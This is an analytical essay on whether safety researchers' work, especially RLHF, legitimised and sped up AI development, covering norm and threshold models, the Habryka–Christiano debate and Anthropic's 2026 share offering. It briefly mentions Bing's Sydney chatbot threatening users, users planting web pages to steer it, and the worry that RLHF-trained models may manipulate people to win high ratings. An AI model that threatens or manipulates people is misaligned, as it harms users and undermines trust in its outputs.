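The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri treats social norms as rules that people prefer to follow under certain conditions. Bicchieri and Xiao (2008) name two kinds of expectation that influence whether someone obeys. Empirical expectations are about what others will do, and normative expectations are about what others think one ought to do. Because both concern other people, a norm can collapse even if nobody's private opinion of the behaviour has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's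 *Social Norms*, people's behaviour comes to match their views of what is right only if they prefer to conform when others do and believe that others will.

Suppose a researcher has a method that would make AI agents more capable but doesn't publish it. She expects her colleagues to hold back similar results and thinks they would disapprove if she published hers. If a team she has never heard of then publishes such a method, she becomes less sure that everyone is holding back, but she learns little about what her colleagues approve of. If the paper comes from the safety researchers whose disapproval she feared, she also becomes less sure that they would disapprove.

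Experiments give some support to this picture. In *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2020) had people choose repeatedly between giving and taking in a donation task. Participants regarded taking as inappropriate, but those who saw others do it became less likely to behave well because their beliefs about the norm had changed. The effect was large among people who had been obeying the norm, while those who had been taking from the start did not change.

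The later version of the study, *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (2022), found that participants who didn't feel close to the people they watched copied bad behaviour but not good, so compliance fell quickly. When participants did feel close to them, they copied both, and the decline stopped. We therefore shouldn't assume that an unknown researcher's example has no effect. However, giving in a laboratory task is very different from publishing AI research, and the participants were watching each other rather than famous scientists.

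The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out what such influences add up to in a whole group. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), each person has a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must act before that person joins in. Let $F(x)$ be the share of the group with thresholds at or below $x$, and let $r(t)$ be the share that has joined by round $t$. Then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

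and the process stops when $F(r) = r$.

Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, where a threshold is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, and eventually everyone is rioting. If someone with threshold 2 takes the place of the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, and the riot ends there. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 thresholds are the same.

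People also give some examples more weight than others. In another of Granovetter's calculations, a person with a threshold of 50% sees that 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined a riot. Twenty of the 100 are his friends, 15 of them rioting, and he counts each friend twice. He therefore sees the share of rioters as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

The same rule can show why it might matter who goes first. Suppose ten research teams are holding back a kind of capability-relevant method, and one decides to publish regardless of the others. The other nine have thresholds of 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 teams, and everyone counts a respected team as two.

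| Round | Teams publishing if an unknown team goes first | Teams publishing if a respected team goes first | How many the respected case counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The unknown team's paper counts as one, which is below every other team's threshold, so no one follows. The respected team's paper counts as two, which is enough for the two most willing teams to publish. Their papers bring the count to four, and the rest follow. The methods in the first paper could be the same in both cases.

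The result is sensitive to small changes in the thresholds. If one of the teams with a threshold of 2 had a threshold of 1, the unknown team would also have led everyone to follow, and the respected team's reputation would have made no difference. If the lowest threshold among the nine were 3, neither team would have persuaded anyone. Nobody knows the thresholds of real AI researchers well enough to say which case applies.

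Granovetter's simulations are another reason for caution. When he added friendships to the crowd in which only one person riots, the number of rioters rarely rose above five or ten. When he added them to the crowd in which everyone riots, the number most often fell to one. In those simulations people had different friends, whereas all nine teams in the example give extra weight to the same team. A team's reputation can tip a group in this way only if most of the group recognises it.

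### Does a careful company make it "okay for anybody"?

In October 2025 Liron Shapira, who hosts the show *Doom Debates*, made a strong version of the claim about Anthropic, whose leaders build advanced AI while saying it could be extremely dangerous. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Shapira accepted that Anthropic's employees are sincerely worried, but argued that "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI." He called the company arguably the worst offender at "tractability washing". The phrase, which is also a chapter title in the debate *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Communicator*, seems to mean making AI alignment look more solvable than it is.

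A researcher who is unsure whether to work on advanced AI can look at Anthropic and conclude that people who care about safety don't object. Someone might also take Anthropic's work as evidence about the risk, reasoning that if people who understand the danger still build these systems, the danger must be manageable. People could make this second inference without any norm about what is acceptable, and it could even be reasonable if Anthropic's staff know something that outsiders don't.

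Shapira's opponent in the debate, the AI safety YouTuber Rob Miles, said that Anthropic was well placed to handle the safety problem, though it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence. This is close to the older chemist's argument for hiring George. If Miles is right, his argument justifies development only by unusually careful companies, and a company is a poor judge of whether it is one of them. A careless company that cited Anthropic's example would be making the mistake that Williams described.

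The word "anybody" is too strong. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were building advanced AI before Anthropic existed, so they can't have been waiting for its example. Not everyone who worries about AI approves of the company, either. Holly Elmore, the executive director of the campaign group PauseAI US, said on Shapira's show, in *Holly Elmore Exposes AI Doom Enablers*, that nobody who works at Anthropic can be serious about safety. She had called one researcher who joined it a sellout. Undecided researchers can see from criticism like hers that some of their peers disapprove. Her criticism also supports Glover's prediction that people who do a kind of work while warning against it will look like hypocrites.

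The claim is more plausible for people who hadn't yet decided, such as a student choosing a laboratory. For them, Anthropic's existence may have removed a reason to stay away. Shapira's remark is an argument and doesn't measure how many such people there were.

### Are reputations harder to replace than labour?

Norm effects are the difference between what other people do when a respected team publishes and what they would have done if it hadn't. That difference is counterfactual, so a complete version of the direct calculation would include it. Norm effects can be good as well as bad. For example, a respected team might draw other researchers towards a safer method.

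Replaceability applies to them too, but the relevant replacement may be a different person. Suppose, in the ten-team example, that the unknown team would have published the same method in the same month. The respected team's technical contribution then adds nothing, because everyone would have had the method anyway, but its example still leads nine other teams to publish. If a second respected team would have led the same nine to publish eighteen months later, the first team has brought the change forward by eighteen months for each of them, or 162 team-months. Whether this is good or bad depends on what they publish.

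A reputation for caution seems harder to replace than technical skill. A company can usually hire another engineer with similar skills, but a reputation for caution takes years to build, through things like giving unwelcome warnings or turning down attractive projects. The person who steps in after a principled refusal is also likely to lack those scruples, like George's rival, and colleagues who worry about safety will give that person's example less weight. $E_{\text{other}}$ may therefore be well below $E_{\text{self}}$ even when the two people are equally good at the work.

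But this advantage probably shrinks as more people use it. The first well-known safety researcher to join a project may change many minds, while the tenth gives observers little new information. Companies can also build their own safety credentials, and outsiders who see that a company has a safety team may not know or care who is on it. Researchers also damage their reputations when they do things their admirers dislike, as Elmore's remarks suggest. The argument is therefore strongest for the first few trusted people to do something their peers have been avoiding. Once the practice is common, a trusted researcher may be almost as replaceable as anyone else.

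### The developers who never asked permission

All of this assumes that someone was waiting to see what safety researchers would do. The natural reply is that most AI developers never sought their permission. They build AI because it is interesting or profitable, and would have gone ahead whatever a safety team published.

This is partly true. The article that quoted Shapira was mainly about David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, who had accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of fear-mongering to win favourable regulation. Albergotti thought Clark and Amodei were sincere, but people who see safety concerns as a commercial tactic are unlikely to treat safety researchers as moral authorities. In the donation experiment, too, participants who had never followed the norm did not react when others broke it. In the threshold model, developers who never followed the norm have thresholds of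 zero. If seven of the ten teams were like this, a respected team's example could affect at most the other three, or two if it was one of those three.

How much those few matter depends on what they would have contributed. Restraint by ordinary competitors would have changed little, but if the few included the most skilled researchers, or people whose refusal would have worried a government, the effect could be far out of proportion to their number.

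The same reply also weakens the case for restraint. Developers who don't treat a safety team's paper as permission probably won't treat its silence as a prohibition, so $R$ is also close to zero for them. Developers in between have held back so far but feel little connection to safety researchers. If they behave like the participants in Bicchieri and colleagues' later study, they would follow a safety team that went ahead and ignore one that held back.

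## Did RLHF research speed up the AI race and make chatbots acceptable?

RLHF went from an experiment with simulated robots in 2017 to ChatGPT in November 2022, and safety researchers did much of the work in between. RLHF is therefore the obvious case for testing whether they changed what others accept. But most of the debate has been over how much sooner dangerous AI will arrive because of this work. The people involved estimated a few days to a few months.

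### From a backflip to a chatbot

OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran the first experiments together. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train programs on goals that people can recognise but can't easily write as a formula. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a program playing an Atari game. The contractors took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. One network learned to predict their choices, and another learned to earn the reward that the first one predicted. The contractors judged less than 1% of what the programs did, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

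Other researchers had been training programs on human ratings for years. RLHF Book's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, a 2026 lecture, begins the history with a 2008 system called TAMER. Christiano and colleagues wrote that their algorithm followed the same basic approach as two papers from 2012 and 2014, but they made it work with modern deep learning and on much more complicated tasks. Given these predecessors, someone else would very likely have developed RLHF eventually, though we can't tell from this history how long it would have taken.

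The paper gave two reasons for the project. Training on human judgement "could increase the reach of machine learning more broadly", and it might help with the worry that AI systems will pursue goals different from ours. The paper therefore presented the commercial appeal openly, and did so before making the safety argument.

According to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, applying RLHF to language models took longer than Christiano had planned. He tried a prototype in mid-2017 with an older kind of network, but the results didn't justify a larger version. He hoped to have a proper version by the first half of 2018, which turned out to be about 2.5 times too optimistic. The team that finished it in 2019 had to build much of its own software for training large language models. A follow-up project improved the method until it seemed ready for use in products, and some members of the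 team then began putting it into OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team. Some safety researchers therefore worked on putting the method into products themselves, in addition to publishing it.

### What InstructGPT showed

The product was InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3 that Ouyang and colleagues described in 2022. Labellers first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which labellers had also written, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers. Labellers then ranked between four and nine answers for each of about 33,000 other prompts. This was an efficient way to collect comparisons, because ranking nine answers produces 36 pairwise comparisons. The researchers used the rankings to apply RLHF to the imitation model.

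The best-known result is that labellers preferred a small tuned model to a GPT-3 more than 100 times its size. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers preferred the tuned one 85% of the time, or 71% of the time if GPT-3 got a prompt with examples to help it follow instructions. InstructGPT also beat the imitation model, which had learned from the written answers but not from the rankings, about 73% of the time. That result is less well known, but the later dispute depends more on it.

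The researchers concluded from this that "the cost of increasing model alignment is modest relative to pretraining" and that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was then a better use of money than training larger ones. A company with no interest in safety could have acted on that advice.

The researchers also wanted other developers to use RLHF. Since a high alignment tax could put developers off, they called their results "good news for RLHF as a low-tax alignment technique". This is an attempt to change what others do, but it relies on price and performance, so it would have worked equally well for a team with no reputation for safety.

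Press coverage mentioned both benefits. ITPro's *OpenAI's new AI model promises to be “more truthful and less toxic”* reported that the new model would also follow users' intentions better. In VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls out new text-generating models that it claims are less toxic*, Connor Leahy, a co-founder of the open research group EleutherAI, called the performance impressive and thought RLHF would probably become a standard.

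ChatGPT followed in November 2022. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods but with small differences in the data. Trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, then ranked alternative replies. The company started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year, and let anyone use the chatbot for free.

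### The $10 billion estimate

Habryka and Christiano argued about the consequences in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT alone had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had started an arms race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF.

Christiano found the figure unreasonable, so Habryka tried to check it. He put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion, and guessed that about half of this could vary with market conditions and the success of products. About half of that variation, he thought, came from products:

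$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times \$200\text{–}500\text{ billion} = \$50\text{–}125\text{ billion}$$

ChatGPT would need to account for 8% to 20% of this to be worth $10 billion. Habryka thought that share was about right for what was by far the biggest AI product in years. But he had worked backwards from the $10 billion, so the calculation shows only that his guess wasn't absurd. When UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his estimate of its impact by half.

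Another commenter thought the totals were too high, because large technology companies couldn't hire people fast enough to spend that much. But a smaller total doesn't necessarily help Christiano's side, because an extra $10 billion would be a 10% increase if the world invested only $100 billion.

Christiano also objected to the way Habryka assigned credit. GPT-3 mattered too, as did Google's decisions, the existence of OpenAI and Microsoft's willingness to invest in it. If each of these got an effect as large as ChatGPT's, he thought, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment. This objection is weaker than it looks. If two founders each couldn't have started a company without the other, each made the whole difference to whether it exists. And as a commenter explained, independent causes add up through their variances. A hundred causes that each move investment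 by $10 billion up or down produce a typical variation of only $100 billion:

$$\sqrt{100 \times 10^2} = 100$$

Christiano and Habryka disagreed less than they had thought. Christiano had not realised how broadly Habryka defined AI investment, and said he would probably accept that ChatGPT had raised it by 2% to 5%. He guessed that an increase of this size could bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most tasks, by one or two weeks, or by less than a week if the increase lasted only a year. Counting all of ChatGPT's effects, he thought that never releasing it would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

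Habryka's answer was eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and guessed that this made it three to five times as harmful as that other investment. He also thought there was a small chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race.

| | Habryka | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| Extra investment due to ChatGPT | $10 billion at first, with the estimated impact later raised by half | 2–5% of the total |
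| How much sooner AGI arrives because of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 1–4 weeks |
| RLHF's part in ChatGPT's impact | At least half | Small, since training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect |

The last row matters most for estimating RLHF's effect. By Habryka's numbers, RLHF accounts for at least four to eight weeks of speedup, before allowing for other people who might have developed it. By Christiano's numbers, it accounts for a small part of a speedup of one to four weeks.

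Christiano separately guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years, and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He added them in a footnote long after he wrote the post, because readers had interpreted it very differently. One of those readers was Michael Nielsen, who argues more broadly that alignment work helps make AI marketable.

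Habryka worried less about investment than about ChatGPT bringing new competitors into the race. He considered Microsoft and Google much less careful than the existing leaders, and he expected regulation to be harder with both of them committed to AI. Another commenter replied that large companies often support rules that hurt their smaller rivals, and that a shock like ChatGPT could make the public keener on regulation. Either effect on regulation would be hard to measure in weeks.

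### Did RLHF make the models more capable?

Habryka began by claiming that RLHF was roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. That was wrong, because ChatGPT used a GPT-3.5 model, which, as Christiano pointed out, was significantly better than GPT-3. Christiano offered other explanations for ChatGPT's success. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly to ordinary users instead of serving software developers, and had made it much easier to try. People also hadn't noticed how good language models already were. Another commenter attributed nearly all the excitement to a free, convenient chat window.

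Two other OpenAI models seemed to offer a cleaner test of RLHF's effect. Both apparently started from GPT-3.5, but OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by imitation, without the reinforcement learning step, and text-davinci-003 with full RLHF. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement from 002 to 003. A commenter who used OpenAI's models most days said the big jump had come earlier, between the untuned model and 002. Someone else had run small Turing tests on 002, found its dialogue unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was clearly better on the day it came out.

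OpenAI trained 002 on answers that people had written and also on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest. Commenters disagreed about whether to call this reinforcement learning, but it is certainly training on human feedback. Comparing 002 with 003 therefore measures what the last step of RLHF adds, and neither side can use it to show how good the models would have been if nobody had worked on learning from human judgements.

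The 73% result for InstructGPT is closer to the comparison we want, since the losing model had learned only from written demonstrations. It suggests that Christiano slightly overstated how well imitation worked when he said it did nearly as well as RLHF. But labellers may prefer one model's answers fairly consistently even if the difference matters little to customers. The test also used GPT-3, and the gap could have been larger or smaller on a better model.

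What counts as a capability also matters, because RLHF changes both how a model writes and how often it is right, and people reward both. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which did extremely well on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The usual explanation is that it had a more entertaining personality and wrote more concisely. According to the same book, well-executed RLHF also raises scores on popular evaluations.

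Christiano wrote that RLHF didn't appear to increase the capabilities most directly relevant to risk, and that its effect came from making AI more useful. If so, even a large effect on ChatGPT's popularity would be little evidence of how dangerous the model was. But the popularity would still bring in investment, which pays for more dangerous models later. RLHF almost certainly made the models more useful, but people dispute whether cheaper methods would have achieved most of that improvement. On the evidence, they probably would have for ordinary questions.

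### Did it make a chatbot tolerable?

A company releasing a chatbot to the public must also worry about its worst answers. Microsoft learned this in 2016 when its experimental chatbot Tay went badly wrong. In 2022, according to Popular Science's *OpenAI's new chatbot offers solid conversations and fewer hot takes*, users got Meta's BlenderBot 3 to produce racist hate speech almost immediately, and Meta briefly restricted access. The article described ChatGPT as a major step forward, at least at first glance.

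Habryka thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been keeping them from making controversial statements, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this. Christiano replied that the earlier chatbots had simply run on far weaker models.

The InstructGPT results only partly support Habryka's view. Labellers rated InstructGPT's answers as more appropriate for a customer assistant than GPT-3's. But when Ouyang and colleagues didn't tell the models to be respectful, InstructGPT was about as toxic as GPT-3. A model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic they tested, but labellers also liked its answers least, possibly because they were short or degenerate. During training, the researchers told labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when it conflicted with other goals, and they left refusals for later work.

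By the time it launched ChatGPT, OpenAI was trying to make the model refuse inappropriate requests. The launch announcement listed RLHF among the release's safety measures and credited it with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. But OpenAI also ran a separate filter that warned about or blocked some unsafe content, so RLHF can't account for all of the improvement in ChatGPT's behavior.

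In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, soon threatened some of its users. Habryka saw this as strong evidence of how much RLHF mattered. Relying on guesses by the writer Gwern, he believed that Microsoft had instead used supervised training on chat transcripts, the next best method. He called the result "economically unviable", and said that even users determined to cause trouble had done much less damage with ChatGPT. If he was right, RLHF made chatbots commercially viable.

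Sydney's failures had other possible explanations. One commenter agreed with Gwern that Microsoft had trained Sydney poorly. Sydney often repeated itself, while text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not, even though neither had gone through RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users planted pages there to steer it. Habryka admitted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but he offered to bet that Sydney would still fail much more badly than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF.

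The Sydney comparison is therefore weak evidence about RLHF, because it rests on a guess about the training and at least two other things differed. But it does show a gap in the comparison between 002 and 003, since a company can predict little from average quality on ordinary tasks about what will happen when hostile users get hold of a product. One commenter guessed that RLHF made a modest difference to good answers and a bigger one to avoiding bad answers, and that companies decide what to release largely on the second. Bad answers matter much less to someone who can generate five and keep the best, as another reader did, but millions of people don't use a chatbot that way.

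If RLHF made chatbots tolerable, this was harmful only if their earlier awkwardness did some good. Christiano thought it unwise to delay AI by leaving it worse at doing what people want. He compared this to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. The analogy works well for rude or useless answers, which hurt users and do little to reduce the larger danger. It is less convincing if a company's fear of embarrassment was one of the few things holding back a release. ChatGPT's launch suggests that this fear had some effect, since Christiano accepted that one could reasonably see the release as a "really destructive decision" by OpenAI.

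### Did anyone care that it came from safety researchers?

RLHF could have had all the effects described so far even if its inventors had never thought about safety. There was a norm effect only if someone behaved differently because respected safety researchers did the work or approved of it.

Habryka had asked for an example of an RLHF team with no close connection to Christiano's work or opinions. He claimed that Anthropic was the only other capability-focused laboratory with an RLHF pipeline, probably overlooking DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, which *Transforming Human Interactions with AI via Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback RLHF* (2023) names beside ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude as a prominent use of RLHF. But Sparrow doesn't meet his request, because DeepMind had helped to write the 2017 paper and Geoffrey Irving had moved there after starting OpenAI's language model team.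 Many of Anthropic's staff had come from OpenAI too.

The early adopters were therefore largely the people who had developed the method, or their former colleagues. This makes RLHF look less replaceable than Christiano suggested, at least over a couple of years. It also makes an effect on norms hard to find, because these people, many of them safety researchers themselves, needed no signal from safety researchers.

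RLHF was soon adopted more widely, and by 2023 it had become the central method for tuning the leading language models, according to *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of RLHF*, a summary of Casper and colleagues' survey. Later adopters had just watched ChatGPT become one of the fastest-growing products ever, which would have been reason enough to use the method. Leahy had also predicted that it would spread after seeing its performance. Neither side's evidence in the dispute includes a developer who held back from RLHF and then adopted it because safety researchers had accepted it.

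The best candidate for a case where safety researchers changed what others accept is inside OpenAI. Christiano was confident that ChatGPT's builders didn't need his team's work, largely because their leader, John Schulman, specialised in reinforcement learning and had moved to language models after the success of GPT-3. Habryka answered that Schulman was partly motivated by safety, and guessed that he would not have worked on RLHF if Christiano had argued forcefully that it was removing an obstacle to commercial use. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

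The two men disagree about $R$, the acceptance that research loses when a respected person refuses to do it and explains why. Schulman is listed first in the acknowledgements of ChatGPT's launch announcement. He and eight others on that list also helped to write the InstructGPT paper, including Lowe and Jan Leike, who led the teams behind it. So the group that built ChatGPT overlapped with the one that had developed RLHF for safety reasons, and some of its members might have listened to an objection from their colleagues. Whether enough of them would have listened to delay the product depends on a few individuals and can only be guessed. Neither side offered evidence beyond an impression of Schulman.

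Habryka also recalled two years of conversations in which he had warned that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. As he remembered it, defenders of the work mostly denied that the bottleneck existed, arguing that if it did, capability researchers would already have been working on it. They mostly did not argue that others would do the work anyway. He said he might be misremembering Christiano's part in this. If his account is roughly right, safety researchers approved of the work partly because of a bad forecast, and a better one might have changed what they encouraged one another to do.

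We can be fairly confident from the history that safety researchers' labour brought RLHF into products earlier. We can't separate the effect of their labour from the effect of their approval, because they supplied both at the same time. To isolate the effect of approval, we would need a similar method from a team with no reputation for safety, or a case in which well-known safety researchers publicly objected to RLHF before companies had a product to protect.

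### A safer method, sooner

If safety researchers did change what developers accept, some of that change may have been good. Before RLHF worked, people trained AI systems on whatever a computer could score automatically, such as the next word in a text or the result of a game. Many people who worried about AI couldn't see how anyone could write human values into such a score. Developers now assume that a model should learn partly from people's judgements of its behaviour. On this view, safety researchers led companies to a comparatively safe method before the companies settled on something worse.

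Whether RLHF was an improvement depends on what developers would have used instead. Some readers of *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* thought RLHF was more dangerous than the models it replaced. They argued that a raw language model predicts the kind of text people write, so we know roughly what to expect from it. They also argued that RLHF changes the model in ways nobody fully understands, and may make it behave more like an agent with its own goals. Christiano replied that nearly all the changes they described also appear after supervised training on demonstrations, and that making a raw model useful through clever prompting brings back most of the same difficulties. He did share one version of the worry, that a model trained with RLHF will probably try to produce whatever people rate highly, even if it has to manipulate them.

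His reply persuasively rebuts the idea that, without RLHF, companies would have sold raw language models, since customers wanted something that followed instructions. The realistic alternative was supervised training plus a collection of fixes, and Christiano himself suspected that the difference in safety between this and RLHF was small. The benefit of adopting RLHF early would then also be small, unless it made developers more willing to use human judgement in later methods. That willingness has had limits, since from about 2024 developers have also trained their models heavily on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check.

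## How does safety work lend credibility to a deployment?

Safety work legitimizes a deployment when a company tells customers or officials about a safety method or the team behind it, and those people conclude that a particular product is safer and then accept something they would otherwise have refused. If any of these steps fails, the safety work has added no acceptance. A hospital that admires the safety team but would have bought an AI adviser anyway isn't an example of legitimation. Legitimation is also separate from improving the product. RLHF made ChatGPT a better product, and would have done so even if nobody had known where the method came from.

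People can easily be wrong to conclude that safety work has made a product safer, because a method that worked in one test may do little for another product. People also want to know different things about a product. A customer cares whether it will make costly mistakes, an investor whether it will make money, and a regulator whether it will hurt people who never chose to use it.

Much of the recent evidence concerns Anthropic, which has presented itself as the careful AI company since 2021 and first sold shares to the public in November 2026.

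### Customers and the public

A safety reputation can win customers only if they care about something they can't easily check. Anthropic explained its sales differently in the prospectus for its share offering. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the company describing people who try its chatbot Claude, find it valuable and then press their employers to adopt it. Safety methods contribute to that experience by helping to make an assistant polite and obedient, but these customers judge the result for themselves and needn't know who invented the methods.

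Reputation probably matters more when buyers can't easily judge a system by trying it. A hospital can learn in a week whether its doctors like an AI assistant. But if the assistant gives one dangerous answer in every 50,000, a trial of 1,000 answers has a 98% chance of turning up none. The hospital then has to rely on someone's word, and a respected safety team is more credible than a salesman.

The companies seem to think the wider public wants reassurance too. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press that people want to know AI is being developed safely, and that this starts with what the companies do. In the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators said Anthropic and OpenAI appeared to be using their warnings about AI to seek public favour shortly before they hoped to sell shares.

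But safety staff can also alarm people. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people. Davis quoted this in *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved*, a trade magazine column, and called part of Anthropic's public benefit report sobering, but was still excited about using AI at work. This is only one columnist's reaction, but it suggests that a frank warning doesn't always put customers off. The column's title comes from the same report, where the phrase describes a goal, though someone who read only the title could take it for an achievement.

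An experiment could separate the effect of a safety team's reputation from that of product quality. Researchers could offer similar buyers the same product with an endorsement from a well-known safety team, an endorsement from an unknown one, or none. They could also vary how often the product makes serious mistakes. If the well-known team's endorsement raised sales of the less reliable version as much as the more reliable one, buyers would be responding to the team's name and learning nothing about the product from it. Anthropic's sales figures can't separate these effects, because customers encountered Claude's quality and the company's reputation together.

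### Recruits and regulators

The evidence is better for recruits. Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, because the founders had left OpenAI largely over safety. Some of these people might have refused to build advanced AI anywhere else. Others might have stayed at OpenAI, in which case Anthropic's reputation only moved them from one developer to another. To measure the effect on AI development, we would need to know how many belonged to each group.

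This attraction has probably weakened. Anthropic now has more than 5,000 employees, and some of its former allies no longer recommend it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed.

A good reputation can make regulators lenient only if they have some discretion and are inclined to trust the company. The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reports that elected officials have seen Anthropic as leaning towards caution and rules. When somebody leaked an AI safety bill that the company had drafted, its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that policymakers had wanted to know what its proposals would look like as legislation. Anthropic had therefore shared the draft with a few congressional offices. Such access is valuable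 whether or not the bill is good. Cimino said that the company wanted any override of state laws to be narrow and would revise the wording to say so more clearly. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that this still seemed unacceptable, because the draft did not set a very strong federal standard in exchange.

Other parts of government have been hostile to Anthropic over its views on safety. The company told investors that its positions on AI regulation and safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company listed investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts as possible consequences. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to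 label it a supply chain risk.

A reputation for safety can help with officials who worry about AI and hurt with those who consider the worry a nuisance. The latter are mostly hostile to the company's advocacy and its restrictions on how customers may use its models. An official who dislikes both might still find the company's technical safety methods reassuring.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present dangers such as military AI. If she is right, a company can gain credibility by publicly warning about existential risk while officials neglect those present dangers.

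### Investors and the case against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before trading began, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, while racing to achieve it first. They also accused it of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suited it. They concluded that Anthropic is not a safe AI company.

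According to Constantin's *'Not a safe AI company'* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. In its own release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the Center describes itself as joining a coalition. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, played down the worry in 2022 that companies' safety work would falsely reassure people, but four years later he was warning about that risk himself. Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF and debate at OpenAI, also signed the statement.

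The Center's detailed charges included Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause development on its own. According to Mint, the Center also accused the company of trying to weaken AI bills in California and New York.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when The National asked about the statement in November. The reason may have been the rules that limit what a company can say around a share offering, which Anthropic had cited when it declined to comment on an October column, Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reports that on the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe and would stay under human control. Later that month, a spokesperson gave Nolan a broader answer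 to the company's critics, saying that Anthropic wants to show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that AI companies compete on safety.

The spokesperson's answer implies that part of the charge is true, because companies can compete on safety only if it attracts customers, staff or investors. The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic has earned that appeal.

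Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) only partly supports the claim that safety attracted investors. Its first page links the company's legal structure to its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members are meant to have no financial stake can elect most of the board. The phrase "Company Purpose" appears 42 times in the prospectus. But the competitive advantage Mint highlighted was a "virtuous cycle" in which each version of Claude helps build the next.

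Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic had played down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. He thought the company wanted to claim a great mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal company. If so, Anthropic's lawyers and bankers did not think extra spending on safety would sell shares. Investors may still have liked its reputation for safety for other reasons, such as that a careful company might have fewer scandals or find it easier to hire.

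The share price isn't enough to settle this. Mint put the company's value in the offering at about $1.5 trillion, and the company ended its first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, so the statement clearly didn't deter every investor. By 28 November its value was closer to $1 trillion. Investors also had much else to consider, including revenue that had grown from $1.2 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion a year later.

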